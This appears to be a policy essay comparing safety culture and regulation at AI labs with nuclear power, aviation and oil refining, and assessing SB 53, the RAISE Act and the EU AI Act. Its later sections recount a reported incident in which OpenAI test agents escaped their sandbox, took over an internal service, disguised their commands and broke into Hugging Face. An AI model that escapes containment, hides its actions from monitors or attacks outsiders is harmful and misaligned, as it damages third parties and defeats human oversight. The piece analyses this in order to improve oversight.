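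Staff numbers seem closer to evidence of conduct, since salaries cost money. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone focused on AI safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. If Wang's guess about the petition is right, frontier developers employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people, and a large airliner, which holds perhaps 350, would carry about 2 percent of them. The 100 or so people whom Anthropic moved to safety work in November were also about 2 percent of its staff, which thezvi puts at roughly 5,300.

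These percentages depend on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who closes a sandbox's internet connection may belong to the infrastructure team, while a safety researcher may be studying models that don't exist yet. A higher percentage would be reassuring only if the extra people had the time and authority to make changes.

### When a commitment held

Some safety policies have changed what companies did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its safety policy's threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic has also kept filters that sometimes block legitimate scientific work. In the reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei lists these filters among the sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. Anthropic also lost time or sales by delaying Mythos, as did OpenAI by holding back GPT-6.1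 Astra.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was more expensive. When it wouldn't drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the government labelled it a supply chain risk, which Turner says damaged its business with other companies. This happened within days of the change to the pause pledge, so the same founders, board and trust kept one commitment at great cost and gave up another. Losing customers is different from losing a technological lead, but the governance structure can't explain why Anthropic kept only one of the commitments. Its leaders believed in the weapons restrictions but had stopped believing in a unilateral pause.

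In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi argues that rules are hopeless without a strong safety culture because people determined to get around them always will. The record supports a weaker claim, that commitments held when the people in charge wanted to keep them. No frontier developer's board or policy is publicly known to have forced unwilling leaders to accept a large sacrifice for long. OpenAI's directors came closest in 2023, but the staff opposed them.

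However, outsiders would miss some successes. A company may not announce that its safety committee persuaded managers to drop a risky release, whereas newspapers soon report that a safety team has been dissolved. A policy can also influence undecided leaders, because worried employees can cite it and managers have to explain any exception. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Opus 4 in roughly this way, since its policy called for them before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous.

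Anthropic told investors that one of its main advantages was a "low-ego, truth-seeking" culture, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If that is true, its formal structures have not been tested much so far. They would be tested more if a later chief executive wanted to release a model that the safety committee thought too dangerous, and the employees' fortunes depended on the launch.

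## What aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries show

AI developers' boards and safety policies are only a few years old, so nobody knows how well they will work over decades. Nuclear plants, aircraft makers and oil refineries have operated under detailed safety laws for much longer, and official investigators have examined company records after their worst accidents. This evidence helps test whether rules work at a company with a poor safety culture, and whether a good culture lasts without rules.

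In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) base their warning about AI companies on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Disasters alone can't show how much rules or attitudes matter, so studies of many ordinary workplaces are also helpful.

### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, but the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing what was lost. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

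Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had made the same mistake with the pumps. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. In 1978 an engineer at the company that built both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but those instructions had not reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

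President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and university president. It concluded that organisations, procedures and, "above all", people's attitudes had to change. Technical repairs would not be enough if the same organisations made them in the same spirit as before. The commission was most worried by the belief that nuclear plants were already safe enough. It also thought the industry and its regulator had come to equate meeting regulations with being safe.

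For example, according to Time's *Energy*, the operators' training met the standards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but Kemeny's commission found those standards "shallow". The NRC proposed to fine the plant's owner $155,000, the most the law allowed.

The rules in force before Three Mile Island were poor, although the accident is often used to illustrate the limits of rules. Companies applying for a licence had to analyse accidents in which one thing failed, but at Three Mile Island several things failed independently. The commission also thought the regulator still had some of the outlook from when the government's job was to promote nuclear power. Someone who favours regulation could fairly conclude that the plant needed a stricter regulator.

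After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, each US nuclear utility knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. Before the end of the year, they set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, whose title refers to this shared risk, describes the result as a surprising success for self-regulation.

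Most of INPO's reviewers know how to run a nuclear plant, and some are on loan from other utilities. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which INPO helped to write, describes the current system. A team of about 18 to 25 specialists carries out a full peer review, and INPO sends an often smaller team midway between full reviews. Reviewers watch operating crews handle simulated emergencies, examine work such as maintenance and radiation protection, and assess the plant's leadership and safety culture. The plant gets an overall score from 1 to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the results in person.

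At that meeting, the team often passes on worries it can't yet prove. A regulator would struggle to fine a company over an inspector's unproven worry about the maintenance department, but an experienced colleague can raise it privately. In 2011, Oil & Gas Journal reported that INPO also presented every plant's grade at a conference of utility chief executives, so managers with poor results had to face their peers.

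INPO also tries to prevent a repeat of the lost warning from Davis-Besse. Plants must report the most urgent events within six working days. INPO looks for those with wider lessons and sends recommendations to every member. Members must act on recommendations in the two most serious categories, and reviewers later check whether the measures worked.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, contrasts INPO's voluntary membership with the NRC's compulsory rules. GAO, the congressional auditor, compared the two organizations' standards in a 1991 review.

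| | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every American utility with a nuclear plant, voluntarily | Every nuclear plant, by law |
| Standard | Excellence, above the legal minimum | The legal minimum |
| Who sees the findings | Mainly the plant, its owner and other members | Mostly anyone |
| What happens to a plant that won't improve | Pressure from other chief executives and on the company's board | Fines, binding orders or a shutdown |

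Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows why the last row matters. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect, and the company changed its leaders only after the government closed the plant. The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. During the shutdown, INPO's president told the owner's board that the company's recovery plan wouldn't fix its management, and the two top executives soon left.

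The NRC and INPO together can still miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The NRC had earlier let the plant's owner postpone an inspection, partly to save the owner money, according to the NRC's inspector general. In 2003, INPO began special visits to look for such leaks.

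American nuclear plants have become much safer and more reliable since 1979, but INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience. The case supports combining strict peers with a regulator that can close a plant, but gives little support to relying on either alone. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections, but Peach Bottom is a reason to worry about cutting them.

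### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competition. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing fitted larger engines to its old 737 because that was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. If the FAA, the American aviation regulator, accepted the plane as a variant of the existing 737, airlines wouldn't have to pay for simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training.

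The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who represented the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. This helps because the people who designed an aircraft know the most about it. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, in *Changing Business as Usual*, called a similar arrangement at Boeing "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". It based that judgement on aviation's safety record between 1955 and 1991, when the number of flights grew at least tenfold while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five, so the risk per flight fell roughly thirtyfold or more.

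But a regulator that gets its information from the company can't judge what the company leaves out. As Kroll and colleagues recount, Boeing argued that MCAS's success on a military tanker was enough evidence to use it on the MAX. The tanker's version compared two sensors, while the MAX version relied on one. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know that Boeing had made it more powerful and extended it to low speeds.

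Congressional investigators later found that Boeing also hadn't told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds, which allowed the company to rate an MCAS failure as less than catastrophic and to justify using one sensor. NASA's engineers had complied with their rules in a similar way, by classifying damaged seals as acceptable.

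The FAA also performed poorly. Its managers sometimes overruled their own engineers, Barkett and colleagues note. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Congress had tightened the rules on delegating certification work a few weeks earlier. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers hadn't refitted four bolts. This suggests that better certification rules hadn't made Boeing careful everywhere, though it doesn't prove that the new law failed, because the mistake was in manufacturing rather than certification.

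Boeing's motives fit the argument that competition causes safety failures. The outcome is a problem for the view that binding law is the remedy, because Boeing, like every aircraft maker that sells in America, was already subject to it. The FAA's rules restrained Boeing less than they should have because the company produced much of the evidence the FAA relied on, and the agency had stopped checking it carefully enough. Flying still remained very safe overall, which weakens any claim that this case shows regulation doesn't work.

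### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. A faulty gauge gave them a false reading, and an alarm didn't sound. The liquid overflowed into a drum, shot out of its open chimney and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

In 2002, BP had considered replacing the drum, a 1950s design. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that the company decided against it for several reasons, including cost pressure and an exemption in federal air pollution rules. BP had also aimed to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005, even though much of the refinery was in disrepair.

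In 2004, the BP refinery's recorded injury rate was the lowest in its history. After the explosion, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had failed to distinguish personal safety, such as preventing slips and sprains, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials inside the pipes and tanks. Managers had measured and rewarded personal safety and taken good results as a sign that process safety was fine too.

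Five years without a major explosion is weak evidence that a refinery is well kept. Suppose a well-kept refinery has a 1 percent chance of a major explosion each year and a neglected one has a 5 percent chance. The chance of going five years without one is about 95 percent at the first and 77 percent at the second. Most neglected refineries would therefore have the same clean record as well-kept ones, and a campaign about handrails could make their injury figures look better.

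AI developers could make the same mistake. A drop in rude or false answers is good for customers, but it is weak evidence of whether an agent can get out of its sandbox. Even a drop in small escape attempts would be reassuring only if small attempts and disastrous ones had the same causes.

Since 1992, a federal rule had required refineries such as Texas City to analyse their own hazards, write procedures and maintain their equipment, an early example of management-based regulation. But inspectors rarely carried out the thorough checks that would have shown whether a refinery followed its plan. BP could therefore have a safety programme on paper while its plant decayed. The case weakens the argument for laws that rely on a company's own documents, but it doesn't show what such a law would achieve with proper inspection.

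BP then had a chance to change its culture under close supervision. The Baker Panel made ten recommendations, and an independent expert reported each year on BP's progress in carrying them out. In his report for 2009, he wrote that BP had completed nearly all the planned steps at its American refineries on schedule, though much work remained. On 20 April 2010, a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. The expert monitored only refineries, so his reports may have been accurate. But an investigator for the US Chemical Safety Board saw an "eerie resemblance" between the blowout and the earlier refinery disaster, according to Insurance Journal (2012). BP had again concentrated on injury rates, as had the rig's owner, Transocean.

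Offshore drilling also allows a rough comparison of companies under different laws. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. After the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain required operators to show that they had a complete system for managing their risks. In America, the oil industry's main lobby group opposed a similar requirement for years, and the government imposed one only after the 2010 blowout. The oil spill commission attributed the gap to both culture and regulation. But if a company's culture alone determined its safety, companies that operated in both places should have had similar safety records in each.

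The new American rules didn't quickly change attitudes. ISHN's *CSB* (2016) reports that the Chemical Safety Board still found a culture of minimal compliance in the Gulf six years after the blowout.

### What happens across many workplaces

The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the state's safety inspectorate chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The study found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

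Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes inspected workplaces look worse than the rest. Random selection avoids that bias. It also means that inspectors didn't pick companies for their good attitudes, so the result shows that enforcement can reduce harm at ordinary companies without anyone first reforming their culture. The result doesn't show whether injuries fell because managers feared fines or because they learned something from the visit. It also concerns everyday injuries, the same measure that misled BP, so it doesn't show how much inspections reduce rare disasters.

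Voluntary rules did worse in the chemical industry. American manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow shared codes of conduct, but no outsider checked whether they did, and the trade association didn't penalise those who fell short. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tracked about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the government, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

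Companies chose whether to join, and dirtier ones were more likely to, perhaps because they had more need of a good reputation. The study therefore can't prove that membership made any company worse. It also measured pollution, not accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later estimated that the same programme had cut accidents by more than half. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Voluntary programmes may therefore work better against dangers that also hurt the company, which fits Joshua Saxe's explanation of OpenAI's August pause.

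The nuclear industry created INPO after a disaster, and the chemical industry created Responsible Care after another. INPO's members faced expert visits, grades that other executives could see and a regulator that could close a plant. Responsible Care had nothing comparable in its first decade. Both programmes are called "self-regulation", which is one reason why people who cite the nuclear industry and people who cite the chemical industry misunderstand each other.

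Management-based regulation is the closest of these approaches to the new American AI laws. Around 1990, 14 states passed laws that required manufacturers to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it. Most of the laws didn't require companies to carry out the plan. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared more than 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by about 30 percent more than would have been expected without them, but she found the difference only in the first six years.

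Critics of paper compliance might have predicted a worse result. Some managers probably found savings once they had to look for them. The advantage may then have faded because they had already made the easy changes, or because writing the plan had become routine. The states that passed the laws weren't chosen at random and may have differed from the others in other ways. Even if the laws had a real effect, similar rules may work less well for AI labs, because a model's tendency to cheat is harder to find and fix than a leaking pipe.

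The evidence for culture is weaker. Researchers can't easily measure a company's habits, so they ask staff how seriously they think their workplace takes safety, a measure called safety climate, and compare the answers with accident records. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that workplaces with better safety climate scores had fewer injuries. But the correlation was weaker than 0.3, so the scores accounted for less than 9 percent of the differences in injuries.

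They also separated studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured injuries first. Past injuries predicted an organisation's climate score better than the score predicted later injuries, so part of the correlation may exist because injuries lower the score. A worker who recently saw a colleague lose a finger will probably rate the managers lower, whatever they were like before. Dangerous work can also cause both injuries and low scores, since roofers fall more often than clerks and have more reason to complain about safety.

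A good overall rating in a safety survey can hide the most important result, which is whether workers feel safe reporting danger. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, reviewers hired by Transocean called the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. In the same survey, 46 percent of the crew thought some colleagues were afraid of reprisals for reporting danger. An AI company that surveys its staff should publish the answers about fear of reprisals separately.

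The evidence that law improves safety includes a randomised study, while the evidence for culture is mostly correlational. This doesn't show that law matters more, because a state can choose which workplaces to inspect by lottery, but nobody can randomly assign honest managers.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is too new for the lessons of older industries to apply. They have a good point about organisations, since OpenAI didn't need a new science of AI to keep its agents away from a service they had already taken over, or to decide who could stop a test. Five other differences between AI and those industries are more serious.

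Engineers understand the physics of a reactor or a refinery well enough to calculate the temperature at which fuel melts or the pressure at which a tank bursts, so legislators can set limits with a margin of safety. AI developers can't calculate from a model's design what it will do when given an impossible task. This weakens the case for prescriptive law, because legislators don't know which limits to set. It also weakens the case for relying on culture, because careful staff can't guard against a danger they don't recognise, though they may stop when something surprises them.

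Nuclear and aviation inspectors also work from standards that experts have argued over for decades. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes even the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. The lack of standards mainly weakens the case for law, because without a standard an inspector can check only whether a company did what it said it would. Borrowing the industry's own standards has risks. The American government did this with offshore drilling, and an industry representative told the oil spill commission that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator". A government can pay for independent standards, but developing them takes time.

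AI systems also change faster than nuclear plants. A nuclear plant runs for decades and hardly changes between reviews two years apart. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusions of an AI audit may become misleading within days or weeks. This weakens the case for laws that depend on one approval or an annual inspection. It weakens the case for culture less, because staff with good habits and the authority to act can respond the same day. Even in AI, some things change slowly enough for a yearly inspection, such as who has the power to stop a test.

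Older industries learned from accidents that were frequent but survivable. Aviation had more than a dozen major accidents a year in the 1950s, and California's inspectors could count thousands of injuries. AI developers have plenty of minor incidents but no catastrophe to compare them with, so nobody knows which minor incidents matter. This weakens the cases for both regulation and better culture, because regulators and managers can't tell whether their changes have reduced the risk of catastrophe.

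The last difference is who suffers from a company's safety failure. American utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies and could pass much of the cost of safety on to their customers. They didn't compete for business, so they could tell each other about their mistakes and had good reason to police each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a scandal at one may help another. Anthropic has warned investors that an accident anywhere could cause a backlash against the whole industry, but both it and OpenAI raised billions within about four months of the Hugging Face break-in.

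This weakens the case for relying on culture or self-regulation and strengthens the case for law, because a regulator would have to create the shared threat that nuclear utilities already felt. Even in nuclear power, companies may now feel that threat less. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors, many of them Silicon Valley start-ups, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

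## What AI laws require of companies and what they miss

Inspectors rarely checked whether BP's Texas City refinery followed the federal safety rule that covered it, and the FAA judged the 737 MAX largely on Boeing's own evidence. Among the main new laws on frontier AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act depend even more heavily on companies' own accounts, while the European Union's AI Act depends on them somewhat less.

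### What the three laws require

The EU AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, adds deadlines.

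These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission can now demand documents, test models itself, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines. Before fining a company, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply, so a fine by December would have been unusually quick.

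SB 53 mainly requires a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its own danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

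The RAISE Act follows California's law closely but has a shorter reporting deadline and does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 training operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Largely the same developers as SB 53 |
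| What they must publish | A summary of training data; most safety documents go to the AI Office | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | A safety framework and reports on new models |
| What they must report, and how fast | Serious incidents "without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
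| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat violation |

Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that California makes companies disclose safety information to the public, while Europe has them send it to regulators. Regulators can demand more detail than a company would publish, but journalists and rival researchers can't check information that only regulators receive.

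California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for these companies. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million every 13 minutes. If a developer gains $50 million by skipping a week of safety work and has a one in five chance of getting caught, then by the rule from the two-lab example, only a fine above $250 million would deter it. The European maximum exceeds that amount for any company with annual revenue above about $8.3 billion. California would have to prove more than 250 separate violations to exceed it.

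### Enforcement under older laws

In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. California relied on older law when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law.

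California's suit would force OpenAI to monitor its tests and secure the environments it runs them in, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta also wants $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of the 80 incidents he cites, or more than $42 million if it counted each of the more than 17,000 automated actions in the Hugging Face attack. The changes to testing could matter more than either penalty.

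OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab had identified. A court might accept that models commonly misbehave and still ask why OpenAI gave these models a way to get out.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began investigating AI developers in the summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed that the agency sent formal demands for information to both companies in mid-October. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, which relied on Axios, reports that each demand was over 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also intended to question senior executives under oath. It was still gathering evidence and had not accused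 either company of breaking the law.

The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices, and has used that power against companies that failed to protect customers' data. It could therefore act if a developer falsely told customers its tests were secure. Consumer protection law applies less naturally to an attack on another business. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. Ferguson also sits on the White House's AI task force. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes the task force as aimed more at American leadership in AI than at regulating it.

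### Would the laws have caught the July break-in?

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, but Mission Local's later article contains no indication that his office changed its position.

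California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

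They thought each of these conditions was debatable. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. METR later found that some agents had disguised their commands, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests of whether agents would deceive the developer, and OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking.

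Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. A prosecutor could argue that hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company clearly shows such a risk. OpenAI could answer that nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. The company makes this judgement first, and if it decides not to file a report, the state can't easily challenge that decision.

Even if the attack on Hugging Face had been reportable, the deadlines would have fallen after OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July. The earlier warnings are more informative. The table shows when a report on each event would have been due if it had counted as an incident, using the European code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

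| What OpenAI staff had found | RAISE Act, 72 hours | European code, 5 days | SB 53, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents had forbidden internet access | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: agents were using an internal service to communicate and move around the network | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents had taken control of that service | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: agents had broken into Hugging Face | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

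The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. A three-day reporting deadline that covered escapes could have warned a regulator weeks earlier, whereas California's deadline for reporting the June alert would have fallen a day after the agents got in. But no American law required companies to report those warnings, and a report is only useful if somebody reads it and can act on it. California's emergency office can pass reports to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a test.

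None of the laws would clearly have prevented the break-in. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects unreleased models from theft and tampering, and the European Act requires adequate security for the model. Neither duty covers protecting outsiders such as Hugging Face from the model itself. SB 53 frameworks must also address models that circumvent oversight during internal use, but only where the risk is catastrophic. A developer could treat a break-in that costs a third party $10 million as outside its framework.

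Monitor Daily's *Who's Monitoring the Monster?* explains that California can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Any punishment of OpenAI would therefore depend on what its framework promised. If it had promised to suspend tests whenever an agent escaped, the restart on 7 July would have been a clear violation. The rule gives OpenAI a legal reason to leave such promises out of the next version.

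Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, though he was running for Congress when he said so. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a way to shut models down and yearly outside audits. An annual audit could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and July. A general duty to take precautions, backed by a bigger fine, would have given prosecutors more legal options.

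### Models that never reach the public

The research model that did most of the hacking was never meant for release. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, but the law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. A developer could use such a model for years without publishing anything about it.

Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation was "fundamentally limited" because it doesn't cover how companies use AI internally. That slightly overstates the gap in California, where developers must submit their quarterly summaries. But a summary can arrive long after the danger has passed. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, were active for only about three days. The summaries are also confidential, and developers can propose a different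 schedule.

The European Act has a similar gap, because it generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under the code of practice, signatories are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, which helps when the developer plans to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, became widely available on 9 July, between the restart and the break-in. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Act covered Sol but not the model it worked with in the attack.

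Legislators had reasons to focus on release. Most people encounter an AI model as a product, and regulating every experiment would burden researchers who put nobody at risk. SB 53's opening findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts". But a developer's newest model is usually its most capable, and it may have fewer safeguards during testing, so it can be more dangerous to outsiders before release than after.

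Arnold and Llerena want incident reports to cover events that would change what a government believes about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, whether or not anyone was hurt. They would let an agency revise the list of reportable events as models change. To limit the burden, developers could send regular reports on internal models and give only a brief notice during an emergency.

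### What the regulator doesn't know

An incident report under SB 53 must include a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. OpenAI could have filed an accurate report in July without mentioning that staff had seen the agents' messages on 27 June and let the test continue. Arnold and Llerena list the questions such a report need not answer, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings and when the company planned to restart.

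Regulators may also never hear about an incident. Mission Local cites Reuters reporting that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. The FTC can demand documents and question executives, which partly solves this problem, but it has to suspect something before it knows what to ask for.

Information that companies report may also go no further than the agency that receives it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict what officials can share about internal models, even though the federal government handles most threats to national security. Publishing reports would make companies less willing to be frank, and a detailed account of a model's escape could help someone repeat it. A confidential report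 to the right federal agency would avoid both problems.

### Rules that lag behind the models

Bauer-Kahan said no frontier company had reached SB 53's danger thresholds when the law passed in September 2025. Within ten months, an autonomous cyberattack had happened that didn't fit the law's definition of an incident. The law is also slow to update. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend changes once a year to the definitions of models and developers, but not of incidents, and only the legislature can make those changes.

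*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), describes the difficulty as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may act too late. On this account, SB 53 is meant to let companies design their own precautions while producing evidence for better laws, so criticising it for failing to prevent the July attack is a little unfair. But the attack was the most informative event of the law's first year, and what the public learned about it came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, Hugging Face and METR.

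### Plans that companies write for themselves

SB 53 requires a developer to describe in its framework how it approaches each of the ten subjects, but doesn't set a standard for those approaches. A company could write that it isolates test environments "where appropriate" and then leave one connected. An official comparing the framework with the company's records might still find the policy, risk assessment and manager's signature in order, so the company could achieve paper compliance without lying.

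The law may also have changed little about what the leading developers publish. The legislature noted that major companies already published frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can satisfy the transparency rule by including the required details in its usual report on a new model. Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, which shows how a legal minimum can become separate from a company's stronger promises.

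SB 53 offers some protection against empty paperwork. A large developer must follow its framework as well as publish it, and can't make materially false statements about its compliance. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. This is fair to an engineer who makes an honest mistake, but it would also protect a manager who believed, without checking, that every sandbox was secure.

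### How companies shape the law

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, lists changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal models confidential. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. Without that limit, the July break-in would have been much more likely to qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

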